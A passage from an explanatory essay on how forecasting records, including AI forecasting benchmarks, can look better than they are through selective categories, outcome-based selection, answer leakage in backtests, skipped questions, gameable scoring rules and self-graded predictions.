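| At least five relevant articles | 84% | 0.175 | 0.143 | −0.032 |
| All three conditions | 22% | 0.240 | 0.247 | 0.007 |

(One table in the paper gives 84% for the early dates, but the 66% in its text fits three dates out of five better.)

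The "settings" are therefore the two rows with a positive lead. Halawi and colleagues did not use test scores to pick the three conditions, so the conditions are not post hoc categories. All the validation questions had settled by 1 June 2023, and all the test questions opened after that date. The test was a fair trial of rules found on other questions, and most of the advantage disappeared. When the crowd was unsure, the system's lead fell from 0.047 on the validation set (0.199 against the crowd's 0.246) to 0.002 on the test set. At the early dates, the lead became a deficit. Requiring five articles left the system slightly further behind than having no rule.

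Picking the best-looking patterns would cause some shrinkage of this kind by itself, but two other things probably added to it. Halawi and colleagues had tuned the system on the validation questions, which inflated its scores there. One of the GPT-4 versions also had training data up to April 2023, which may have included the outcomes of some of those questions.

The two leads that survived are small. When the crowd was unsure, the system led by 0.002, less than the standard error of either score (0.004 for the system and 0.003 for the crowd), and the crowd had the slightly higher hit rate (58.3% against 58.1%). Neither score was much better than 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%. When all three conditions held, the system led by 0.007, and the paper says that it beat the crowd "significantly", by more than 1.5 standard errors. The usual threshold is about two. If the errors in the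 two scores were independent, the lead would be about 1.1 standard errors, though an analysis of the question-by-question differences could give a higher or lower figure. The paper also warns that its standard errors are probably too small, because it counts forecasts on the same question at different dates as separate evidence.

FutureSearch considered this by far the best of the four papers it criticised, and objected to its title and conclusions but not to the selective rules. Elsewhere the paper counts a difference of more than 0.02 in Brier score as a large margin, which makes the overall deficit of 0.03 large too. FutureSearch thought "There is still a large margin" would have been a fairer summary. The objection is sound because, although the full result appears in the paper, the abstract doesn't mention that the system beat the crowd only on selected forecasts, about half or a fifth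 of the total depending on the rules used, and by very little. The abstract listed for the conference version by Halawi and colleagues has the narrower wording "in a certain relaxed setting", but the text of that version keeps the original phrase.

There is also a good case for selective forecasting, since people in forecasting competitions choose which questions to answer and when, as Halawi and colleagues point out. Their conditions depend on the crowd's current forecast, the date and the number of articles, all of which a user can check before the outcome. A user could follow the crowd on most questions and use the system only when the crowd is unsure, but on the test set this would have improved the overall Brier score by only about 0.001. Averaging the two forecasts helped more. On the uncertain questions, the average scored 0.233, compared with 0.240 for the crowd. Over the whole test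 set, an average that gave the crowd four times the system's weight scored 0.146, compared with 0.149 for the crowd alone.

A later test supports the idea that AI forecasters compare best with an unsure crowd. *TimeSeek* (2026) grouped prediction markets by how far their price was from certainty. Seven of ten models beat the market on toss-ups, and the pattern reversed on markets with a strong consensus. This is partly a result of how the questions are grouped. A market priced at exactly 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster with any reliable information can beat it. More generally, when the crowd is unsure, it has little information and is easier to beat. *TimeSeek* therefore treats its result as a measure of where models compete well with the market, not of which questions are inherently hard.

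Halawi and colleagues also broke their results down by topic and platform, and warned that differences between small groups could be noise. Their figures support the warning. The system had a higher hit rate than the crowd on healthcare and biology (93.8% against 90.6%), on education and research (80.6% against 77.8%) and on questions from the platform INFER (60.0% against 53.3%). These percentages fit a lead of one correct forecast in each case: 30 against 29 out of 32, 29 against 28 out of 36, and 9 against 8 out of 15. The system also had a much better Brier score on INFER (0.247 against 0.310), so a headline could truthfully have said that AI beat human forecasters there, even though the 15 forecasts covered only four questions.

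### Time before the outcome

The date of a forecast can also serve as a category. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) ran a live test called Prophet Arena on events listed by Kalshi. The models forecast each event several times, using the same news summaries and the current market prices. When the outcome was still far off, several leading models had better Brier scores than the market. Both improved as the outcome approached, but the market improved faster and overtook the models near the end. An AI developer or an exchange could therefore truthfully advertise only the results from the period that favors it.

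This pattern has plausible causes. Traders react to breaking news within minutes, while the models in Prophet Arena relied on whatever one search tool had found. The models also often avoided very high probabilities even when market prices implied near certainty. Such hedging lowers their scores only slightly a week ahead, but much more once the answer is almost known. Halawi and colleagues had seen the same hedging in their system, which trailed by less at the early dates than overall. Because the difference appears in two studies with different models and has a known mechanism, it is more credible than one that appears only once in a table.

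Yang and colleagues left forecasts made in the last three hours before the close out of their main results. They argued that these forecasts mostly test access to the latest information, which their set-up held fixed, rather than the quality of a model's reasoning. That is reasonable, but they say they excluded the forecasts because of the time pattern they had found, and the exclusion removes the period in which the market did best. Prophet Arena schedules each new forecast halfway between the previous one and the close, subject to a minimum gap. An event first forecast 64 hours ahead would be forecast again at 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 hours, so a three-hour limit would drop one forecast in six. On the remaining forecasts, GPT-5 scored 0.184 and the market 0.187, each with a margin of error of 0.006.

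The mix of topics also affected the comparison. About three-quarters of the events were about sport, so Yang and colleagues recalculated the scores on smaller sets of events with less sport.

| | As collected (816 events) | Half sport (250 events) | One-quarter sport (152 events) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.179 | 0.146 | 0.128 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.190 | 0.162 | 0.148 |
| Market price | 0.188 | 0.164 | 0.149 |

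The paper's five main models kept the same order when the mix of events changed, but the market's place in that order shifted. Claude Sonnet 4 trailed the market by 0.002 on the events as collected and led it by 0.002 on the set that was half sport, although no forecast changed. Both gaps are far too small to be evidence of skill, but a developer who could choose the mix after seeing the results could still choose whether the model "beats the market".

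### Telling a real strength from a chosen one

A forecaster may really be better at some subjects than others, and users would want to know which. A claimed strength deserves more trust if the forecaster named the category and stated the rule for what belongs in it before seeing any scores. The rule needs exact boundaries, because "questions on which the crowd was unsure" could mean crowd forecasts between 30% and 70% or between 40% and 60%, and someone who tries both has tested two categories.

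Readers can also check whether a company reports results for every category it examined. If it reports a significant lead in one category, they cannot judge that lead without knowing whether the company examined two categories or 40. When the company reports every category, including those where it did badly, readers can adjust for the number examined.

The simplest way to account for the number of categories examined is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by that number. For nine categories, the 5% threshold becomes 0.56%, and the invented forecaster's best category would need a lead of 0.085 to pass, up from 0.055. The correction keeps the chance of any false pass at or below 5%, but it can miss real strengths in small samples. A forecaster with a true lead of 0.05 in one category of 20 questions would pass the corrected test only about 15% of the time. With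 200 questions, the figure rises to 98%.

Another test uses all the categories, so nobody can bias it by picking a favourite. It takes the gap between the forecaster's lead in each category and the overall lead, divides it by the standard error, squares the result and adds up the squares. Comparing each lead with the overall lead matters because a forecaster who is better than the crowd everywhere will lead in most categories without having a special strength in any of them. If nine categories differ only by chance, the sum should be about eight, and it will exceed 15.5 only one time in 20. For the two Opus models in the Polymarket study, the sum is about 30, mostly from geopolitics and finance. Their differences do seem to vary by domain, unless clusters of related questions have inflated the figure.

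Shrinkage gives a better estimate of how large a strength is. It moves each category's score towards the overall score, and moves small categories furthest. Each category keeps a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²/n) of its gap from the overall score, where τ is the standard deviation of the true differences between categories, σ is the standard deviation of a single question's score and n is the number of questions. If τ is 0.03 and σ is 0.2, Sonnet 4.6's entertainment score, which comes from 10 questions, keeps 18% of its gap and moves from 0.036 to 0.161, close to what most of the other Claude models scored there. Sonnet 4.5's weather score comes from 115 questions, so it keeps 72% of its gap and moves from 0.126 to 0.143. The analyst chooses τ by judgement or estimates it from the spread of the category scores, and a larger value would shrink both scores less.

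The most convincing check is to test the category on new questions. If the invented forecaster's best category was only lucky, its expected lead on new questions is zero, and it has a one-in-nine chance of coming top again. The new test covers a single category named in advance, so it needs no correction for the other eight. A test at the usual 5% significance level would detect a true lead of 0.05 about 95% of the time with 100 new questions, but only 44% of the time with 20.

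## Questions selected by how they turned out

When people select questions by their outcomes, collecting more data doesn't correct the bias. If reviewers look only at crises that happened, a forecaster who always predicts a crisis will score better than an honest one, whether the reviewers examine ten crises or a thousand. More data does help when a forecaster advertises a lucky category, because the forecaster will probably do worse in it on new questions.

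### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) points out that public reviews of forecasts tend to follow disasters. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it. An Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter for not warning the public before the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, which killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court later acquitted the scientists. Reviews like these leave out the times when no disaster happened, so "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy".

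Suppose three economists estimate the chance of a currency crisis in each of 100 countries next year. The first gives 80 countries a 5% chance and the other 20 a 30% chance. Crises hit four of the 80 and six of the 20, so these forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The second economist gives every country a 10% chance, and the third gives every country 100%.

| Forecaster | Brier score, all 100 countries | Brier score, the 10 countries with a crisis |
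|---|---|---|
| 5% or 30%, depending on the country | 0.080 | 0.655 |
| 10% everywhere | 0.090 | 0.810 |
| 100% everywhere | 0.900 | 0 |

The alarmist has by far the worst record and gets a perfect score from anyone who reviews only the crises.

Let p be the probability a forecaster believes and q the probability they state. If every case counts, the expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Its slope with respect to q is 2(q − p), so the score is lowest when q equals p, and the forecaster does best by stating what they believe. If only the cases where the event happens count, the second term disappears and leaves p(1 − q)², which is lowest at q = 100% for any p above zero.

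Weaker selection of the same kind causes less exaggeration. If reviewers give a case weight a when the event happens and weight b when it doesn't, a forecaster who believes the probability is p gets the best expected score by stating ap/(ap + b(1 − p)). For example, if reviewers count crises nine times as heavily as quiet years, a forecaster who believes the chance of a crisis is 10% does best by stating 50%. Lerch and colleagues, crediting Gneiting and Ranjan, give the general result that multiplying a proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper.

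When a and b are equal, the best answer is p again, which is why selecting by topic is less harmful. Someone who counts only questions about currency crises, or counts them three times, gives them the same weight whether or not a crisis follows, so forecasters still do best by stating what they believe. The choice of topic can, however, make a forecaster look better by luck.

Forecasts of quantities have the same problem. Lerch and colleagues simulated an ideal forecaster and an exaggerator who added a large constant to the ideal forecast. Over all outcomes, the ideal forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the exaggerator's was 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the exaggerator had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12. This reversal happened only when outcomes were hard to predict. When the signal was strong enough, the ideal forecaster had the lower error on extreme outcomes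 too, so a review of disasters is less misleading in fields where forecasters can predict most of them.

Lerch and colleagues also compared four statistical models of the US economy on data from 1985 to 2011. The model that forecast growth best over all quarters did worse than a simpler one on the roughly 10% of quarters with the weakest growth. Counting only the quarters with high inflation, all four models seemed to predict inflation better four quarters ahead than for the current quarter, which is implausible. The paper also cites a study by Denrell and Fang of the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists, which found that those who did better on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall.

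### Sorting by the forecast instead

The calibrated economist gave the ten countries that had a crisis an average probability of only 20%, which looks like a serious underestimate. If reviewers instead group all the countries by the probability the economist gave them, the apparent underestimate disappears, because 5% of the countries given a 5% chance had a crisis, as did 30% of those given a 30% chance.

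*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) makes the same point about supermarket sales. Every item that sold nothing on a given day was over-forecast, because a sensible forecast of average sales is always above zero. A manager who looked only at those items would conclude that the forecasts were too high, even if they were right on average. Tichy recommends grouping items by predicted sales and checking whether average sales in each group match the prediction.

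Sorting by forecast works well for checking calibration, but contestants can game a comparison if their own forecasts decide which cases count. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency that compares two systems on hours of heavy rain. Suppose an hour counts if either system forecasts at least 20 mm, and the second system's operators see the first system's forecast before issuing their own. They can then forecast 20 mm just to include hours when they expect the first system to do even worse. If only the first system's forecast decides, its operators can forecast 19.9 mm to keep an hour out of the comparison. It is safer to select the hours using an earlier forecast from someone outside the contest.

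Reviewers who care most about extremes can also keep every case and use a score that emphasises errors in that range, as Taggart proposes for rainfall. Such scores can stay proper, but Lerch and colleagues found that they were seldom much better than ordinary scores at identifying the better forecaster. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) replies that they can help when people care about only one range of outcomes, for instance if a forecast is good there and poor elsewhere.

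### Backtest questions that give away the answer

Researchers who backtest AI systems can accidentally select questions by outcome. They need questions that have already resolved, but some questions can resolve early in only one way. "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" could resolve in 2023 only as yes, because it can't resolve as no until 2036. If researchers start with 100 such questions and the event happens early in ten, they can use only those ten, and a system that always predicts yes gets them all right.

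The way questions are selected can also reveal that an answer is no. Paleka and colleagues imagine a question written in 2021 that asks whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a system that knows it is being tested in 2025 on resolved questions can infer that the answer is no.

Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in the dataset of Halawi and colleagues had settled early in this way. In a later dataset by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew that they had settled by August 2024. The system built by Halawi and colleagues had an average Brier score of 0.179. If it had recognised all of the 3.8% and scored zero on them, its average would have improved by about 0.007, as much as its best lead over the crowd on selected questions. Paleka and colleagues do not show that any system exploited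 the clue. To remove it, they recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test. In practice, this usually means waiting for the deadline to pass, even if the event has already happened.

Questions written after the fact have a different bias. Dai and colleagues used language models to turn news articles into questions that could supposedly have been asked beforehand. But news mostly covers things that happened, often in detail that nobody would have thought to ask about. One question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a specific block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Anyone sensible would have said no before the event, but anyone who knew the question came from a news article would have said yes.

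Paleka and colleagues tested how accurate a system could be by using such clues without doing any real forecasting. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on earlier questions from a dataset and tested it on later ones, without giving it any news. For the questions by Dai and colleagues, they report accuracy of over 80% on yes/no questions in their main text, and up to 80% on questions with four options in their appendix, where guessing would get 25%. On questions that people had written for the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, the same kind of model was right only 55% and 59% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

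Adding altered versions of each question with the opposite answer reduces the bias towards yes, but the questions remain oddly specific. Some reasonable questions are also left out because of gaps in the news. If a company closes in early 2025, few later articles will mention it, so a question about its revenue that autumn will probably never enter the dataset, even though a forecaster could reasonably have been asked it in 2024.

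### Answers in search results and training data

Even when questions are well chosen, their answers can leak if the system searches the web. Most backtests rely on a search engine's date filter to exclude pages from after the forecast date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked Google's filter on 393 settled Metaculus questions, collecting about 100 pages for each. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained later information that strongly pointed to the answer, and for 41%, at least one page stated it outright. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. Some pages had been updated since their listed date. Others were old articles with new headlines beside them, such as a 2016 article that displayed a link about a North Korean missile launch in December 2023.

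To see how much this mattered, they gave an OpenAI model different sets of pages for 93 questions. Its Brier score was 0.242 with pages free of later information, about the same as with no search, and 0.108 with only the pages that stated the answer or strongly pointed to it. This difference overstates the effect on a typical backtest, because they chose questions for which a page revealed the answer, and a real system would have to find that page among dozens of others. Even so, it is far larger than most gaps between forecasters in published comparisons.

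Careful filtering can reduce leaks of later information. Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, used a date filter, a language model that screened each result, cut-off dates on data tools, and a block on pages used to settle the questions. A second model then found leaks in about 1.5% of the remaining results. The share of questions affected could be much higher. If a system reads 30 results per question and leaks are spread at random, about 36% of questions would still have at least one leak, though many leaks would be harmless.

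A model may also have learned the outcome in training, since the knowledge cutoffs that developers publish are approximate. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, and it reported no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, because newspapers in October were already discussing a meeting. Instructing a model to ignore what it learned later is also unreliable, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably identify when they learned something.

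### Planting a leak to measure it

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, measured the effect of leaked outcomes by adding them to a model's training text. They took an open model from the Qwen family and trained two copies of it further on the same 95 million tokens (pieces of words) of ordinary text, mixed with news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The first copy's documents stated how the questions had turned out. The second copy got the same documents with the outcomes removed, so both learned similar background but only the first could learn the answers. They randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents.

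On questions with no documents, the twins scored about the same (a difference of −0.003). One document improved the informed twin's Brier score by about 0.01 relative to the other twin's, 16 documents by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. Because the assignment was random and the effect grew with each increase in the number of documents, the leaked outcomes almost certainly caused the improvement. The effect may differ in size for commercial models, where an outcome appears within a much larger and more varied body of text.

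A forecaster that partly remembers the outcome can get most of the gain from knowing it outright. Suppose a leak moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from where it would otherwise be to the outcome. The error shrinks to (1 − w) times its original size, and the squared error to (1 − w)² times. If b is the squared error without the leak, the gain is b × w(2 − w). When w is one half, the forecaster gets 75% of the full gain.

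The formula also implies that leaks help most where the honest forecast would have been badly wrong, so they make a model look good at predicting surprises. If an event happens after an honest forecast of 20%, moving halfway to the outcome gives 60% and cuts the squared error from 0.64 to 0.16. If the honest forecast was 90%, the same leak gives 95% and reduces the error by only 0.0075.

Zhang and Stadie tested this by sorting the questions into five groups according to how wrong the uninformed twin was. With 64 documents per question, the gain rose from 0.010 in the easiest group to 0.128 in the hardest, a 13-fold difference. The gain in the hardest group was still smaller than the formula predicted, because the leak moved those forecasts a smaller share of the way to the actual outcome.

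Sorting questions by how wrong the forecast turned out to be uses the outcome, which can exaggerate the gain in the hardest group. Zhang and Stadie also sorted the questions by how unsure the crowd had been beforehand. From the third where the crowd was most sure to the third where it was least sure, the gains with 64 documents were 0.068, 0.068 and 0.053. The leak helped most on questions with surprising outcomes, but there is little evidence that it helped more on questions that looked hard in advance.

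Outside an experiment like this, leakage is difficult to measure. The usual check is whether a model does better on questions that settled before its cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie made the same kind of comparison for five leading models, using only questions that settled at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, by 0.044 to 0.061. If the stated cutoffs were right, the training data couldn't have contained the answers, but it was more informative about the world just after training than about the world a year later. When Zhang and Stadie tested all five models over the same few months, the differences nearly disappeared.

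A more reliable check compares the model's forecasts with ones the leak can't have affected. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's backtest forecasts with live forecasts from related OpenAI models, and found that GPT-5.5's advantage dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. That suggests a leak, but when they compared it with models from other companies, the drop was only 0.034, which could be due to chance. They found no significant leakage in five other models, though those tests could easily have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10.

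### Whether a leaky backtest can still rank systems

Developers value backtests for their speed, and a leak may matter less if they only want to know which system is better. Paleka and colleagues accept that people mostly use benchmarks to rank systems, and that some of the faults identified in their paper might not change the ranking. Comparing systems on the same questions also removes the noise from differences in question difficulty, which accounted for 62% of the variation in scores in Murphy's backtest.

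The formula for partial memory shows when this argument works. Suppose one system would have a Brier score of 0.20 without leaks and another would have 0.16. If a leak moves both systems' forecasts halfway to every outcome, their scores fall to 0.05 and 0.04. The better system still ranks first, though its lead shrinks from 0.04 to 0.01. If the leak moves the better system's forecasts only 30% of the way, while the other's still move halfway, the better system scores 0.078 and ranks second.

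Real systems often differ in this way, since they have different cutoffs and search tools, and some are better at finding or using a page that gives away the answer. *FinForesight* (2026), a benchmark of financial forecasting, compares backtest scores with live scores over matched one-week periods. On one type of task with ordinary search, backtest scores were better than live scores by 0.066 for GPT-4.1 mini, 0.108 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 0.231 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A harder live week could have widened all three gaps, but it would not easily explain why Sonnet's was more than three times GPT-4.1 mini's. With stricter date controls and a filter for leaks, the gaps fell to between 0.004 and 0.010.

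Researchers can also give every system the same fixed set of evidence. *Hindcast* (2026) replays settled Polymarket questions using only an archive of Reddit posts from before the forecast date. This keeps search from returning later pages, but a model's training data may still include the outcome, so the questions also need to postdate every ranked model's training cutoff.

Leaks are harder to correct for in comparisons with people, because a human crowd that forecast at the time had no access to the leaked information. Even if every AI system benefits equally, all of them gain an unfair advantage over the crowd. A small advantage can change the result. FiveThirtyNine beat the crowd by less than 0.002 in its backtest, about a fifth of the improvement from a single planted document in the twin experiment.

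## Skipped questions, missing misses and surviving winners

A record can also look strong because it leaves out failures. Forecasters skip questions they would probably get wrong, and writers reinterpret predictions that failed. Systems that did badly disappear, and the founders of successful ones talk to journalists and investors.

### Skipping the hard questions

In the invented record of 100 questions, the forecaster who stated 95% on easy favourites and 55% on close ones had a hit rate of 87% and a Brier score of 0.0875. If this forecaster skips the 20 close questions, the hit rate rises to 95% (76 of 80) and the Brier score improves to 0.0475, even though the forecaster's skill and the other 80 forecasts haven't changed. A reader could tell that questions were skipped only from the coverage, which falls from 100% to 80%.

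Skipping questions can improve a forecaster's average Brier score even when the forecaster knows the exact probabilities, because the expected score gets worse as the probability approaches 50%. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) proved in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that a forecaster whose average is p(1 − p), with p below one half, should answer only questions with a true probability below p or above 1 − p. For an average of 0.0875, p is about 10%, so the forecaster should expect any question with a true probability between about 10% and 90% to make the average worse. A forecast between 30% and 70% would make it worse whatever the outcome, because its squared error would be at least 0.3², or 0.09. People often want forecasts most on these uncertain questions.

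### Rules for missing forecasts

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test of AI systems, requires coverage of at least 95% and counts each missing forecast as 50%, according to Dominus (2026) in *The Copier Line*.

A coverage minimum still leaves some room for selection. With a 95% minimum, the invented forecaster could skip five of the close questions and expect a Brier score of about 0.079. If the forecaster could instead delete five forecasts after seeing the outcomes, removing the four easy favourites that lost and one of the close misses would lower the score to 0.051. A coverage figure is therefore reassuring only if forecasters couldn't withdraw answers later.

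Scoring each skipped question as a 50% forecast removes almost all the reward for skipping. If the forecaster skips all 20 close questions and gets 0.25 on each, the overall score is 0.0880, slightly worse than the 0.0875 for answering them. Overconfident forecasters still benefit from skipping, though. Someone who would have put 90% on each close favourite and been right 55% of the time could expect a score of 0.37 on those questions, which is worse than the 0.25 for skipping them.

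The same rule heavily penalizes missing answers on easy questions. According to Dominus, half of the ForecastBench questions taken from prediction platforms have a market price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. A sensible forecast on these questions has an error close to zero, so a system that returns no answer because of a software fault loses nearly 0.25, and its score partly measures whether the software works.

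Some platforms instead score forecasters relative to others on the same question, so that they aren't penalized for answering hard questions. If the platform averages these relative scores, forecasters can still raise their average by choosing which questions to skip. Suppose the crowd puts an event at 5% and a forecaster knows for certain that it won't happen. The forecaster can beat the crowd by only 0.0025 on that question. Sempere and Lawsen observed that good forecasters usually lead by 0.05 or more, so answering it would lower such a forecaster's average lead, even with perfect knowledge.

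Adding up the leads instead of averaging them solves that problem, because even a small lead then raises the total. But it can reward copying. Suppose two people forecast 20% and 60%, and a third copies their average, 40%. If the event happens, the first two have squared errors of 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40, and the copier's is 0.36. If it doesn't, the first two average 0.20 and the copier's is 0.16. The copier gains 0.04 either way without knowing anything about the question, because the average squared error rises with the spread of the individual forecasts. A platform can prevent this by comparing people with the crowd forecast's score, which gives a copier a lead of zero.

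Metaculus's points system in 2021 was different, but it also rewarded answering as many questions as possible. One of the two writers, then among the site's top 50 forecasters, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by copying the crowd's median. At least one person in the top ten had done worse per question than the crowd. Sempere and Lawsen also describe a cruder trick for raising a relative score, which is to open extra accounts and make bad forecasts with them on the same questions.

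Questions that stay open for months also raise the problem of days with no forecast. Good Judgment's public site, Good Judgment Open, multiplied a person's score by the share of the time a question was open during which they had a forecast in place. If a question ended early, that time was shorter, so early forecasts counted for more.

Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and the question otherwise stays open for a year and settles as "no". A forecast for those two weeks gets full weight if the event happens and 2/52 of the weight if it doesn't. This selects by outcome, just as counting crises more heavily than quiet years does, and the same formula gives the best answer as 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or 74%. For an event with a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, the best answer is 88%. (The paper gives 99.86%, apparently because it enters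 1% as 1 rather than 0.01.) Dividing by the question's planned length, even when it ends early, would restore the incentive to be honest.

Forecasters may have responded to this incentive without noticing it. Sempere and Lawsen cite a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021. The crowd's early probabilities were too high, though this single example could have other causes. They also considered whether the flaw might have inflated the superforecasters' reputation. They argue that the original Good Judgment team would still have won its competition even if the flaw had given it a 10% to 20% advantage, because its reported lead over other research teams was 35% to 72%.

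### Leaving out misses and softening them

Suppose a commentator makes 100 predictions, of which 60 come true. If half of the 40 misses go unmentioned, the reported hit rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%. The commentator can raise it to 80% by keeping those 20 predictions and interpreting them as having come true.

| Treatment of 20 of the 40 misses | Reported hit rate |
|---|---|
| Counted as misses | 60% |
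| Counted as half right | 70% |
| Left out | 75% |
| Counted as hits | 80% |

Omission is also easier to detect. Anyone with the original list can find a missing prediction, but a generous reading can only be disputed.

Unusually, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil published a long list of dated predictions and then graded it. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described life in 2009. Early in 2010, Kurzweil counted 108 predictions for that year and judged 102 of them correct or "essentially correct", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. By October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) had divided the same material into 147 predictions and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and three wrong.

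In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided the book into 172 predictions and asked nine volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, graded more harshly.

| Graders | Predictions counted | Judged right | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
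| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 30% | 57% |

"Right" includes "essentially correct" in Kurzweil's grading and "weakly true" in the volunteers'. The remainder were partially correct or impossible to decide.

Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if it would come true a few years late. For example, he predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009, and IBM planned to start running one in 2012. He argued that counting these as successes was fair because he had made his predictions by decade, and because critics had said such things were many decades away or impossible. But only 12 of the 127 successes were late, so most of the gap between Kurzweil and the volunteers must come from predictions he considered entirely correct.

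Many of the predictions that Kurzweil graded correct were loosely worded. His book said that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he graded this correct because people carried smartphones in their pockets and clipped iPods to their sleeves. It also said that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He graded this essentially correct, partly because he counted a printer on someone's desk and expected each processor core to count as a separate computer soon. In both cases, he chose what "computer", "embedded" or "typically" meant after seeing what 2009 was like.

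In another prediction, Kurzweil told an audience in 2005 that computers would disappear by 2010. The later defence was that their functions had moved into phones and tablets. John Rennie replied in IEEE Spectrum that such devices were already popular in 2005. A prediction can't show foresight if it is interpreted in a way that makes it already true on the day it was made.

Kurzweil also complained, fairly, that one critic had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones, leaving out well over 100 that Kurzweil considered accurate. Rennie's examples were also hand-picked, but Armstrong avoided this problem by having the volunteers grade the whole list. Readers pointed out under Armstrong's post that the volunteers may still have been wrong about some facts or read the text uncharitably. The two groups of volunteers differed by 12 percentage points in the share of predictions they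 judged right, so independent grading doesn't produce a single true figure when the wording is vague.

Hit rates also depend on how graders split a passage. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, although the second took no foresight. The hit rate is 50% if the two parts count as separate predictions, but the whole passage is a miss if they count as one.

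Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing his own accuracy, and thought that even 30% was well above chance. That is plausible for detailed claims made ten years ahead, but nobody calculated what a well-informed person would have scored on the same list. After this criticism, Fortune (2017) still printed Kurzweil's statement that 86% of the predictions had been correct, without mentioning that Kurzweil had done the grading.

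### A ledger with fixed wording

The State of AI Report, a yearly review of AI research and business, ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them in the following edition. It never edits the predictions' wording, and it gives a reason for each grade. By July 2026 it had graded 59 predictions as 31 hits, eight partial hits and 20 misses, a hit rate of 53%, or 59% with half credit for the partial hits.

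They count a prediction as partial if it was right in direction but failed a specific condition, for instance because the event happened on a smaller scale or a different company was responsible. The next batch, ten predictions made in 2025, had two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Its hit rate is 20% if partial hits get no credit, 45% with half credit and 70% with full credit. Adding this batch lowered the overall figures to 48% and 57%. They advise readers to treat partial hits with suspicion because they grade their own predictions.

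They are stricter than Kurzweil about dates. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. They marked this a miss in 2019, although chips were central to the dispute by 2022. A 2023 prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model also came true late, and they marked it a miss too. Under Kurzweil's rule, both would count as "essentially correct", and the July hit rate would rise from 53% to 56%.

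A coin toss is also the wrong comparison, according to the page, because most of the predictions concern events with low base rates, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. If such events usually happen 20% of the time, getting 53% of them right would be impressive, yet someone who said "no" to all of them would normally be right 80% of the time. The warning is sound, but the page gives no estimates of the base rates and no probabilities for its predictions. Readers can therefore check the ledger's grading easily, but they can't tell how much skill the hits required.

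### One perfect record in 1,024

The missing failures can also belong to other forecasters, whom the reader never hears about. If 1,024 systems each guess ten coin flips, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. On average one system will have a perfect record, and the chance of at least one is 63%. The owner of such a system can publish its record with no questions skipped and every forecast dated in advance, even though the perfect score was due to luck.

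Even when a few systems have skill, most perfect records can come from guessing. Suppose the ten questions are about uncertain real events instead of coin flips, so skill can help. Ten of the 1,024 systems get each question right 60% of the time, and the other 1,014 guess with a 50% chance of being right. On average, the skilled systems will produce 0.06 perfect records and the guessing systems will produce 0.99, so about 94% of perfect records would belong to systems that were guessing.

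### Profits reported by AI forecasting startups

In 2026, founders of AI forecasting companies began telling stories about trading profits. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from that summer, relays claims that one founder's AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months and that another company was beating the stock market by 25%. *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* (Agarwal, 2026) puts the Kalshi winnings at roughly $1.9 million and attributes them to Theo Summer, who made them before co-founding the company Preseen. Agarwal led an investment in Preseen and so has a financial interest in the story.

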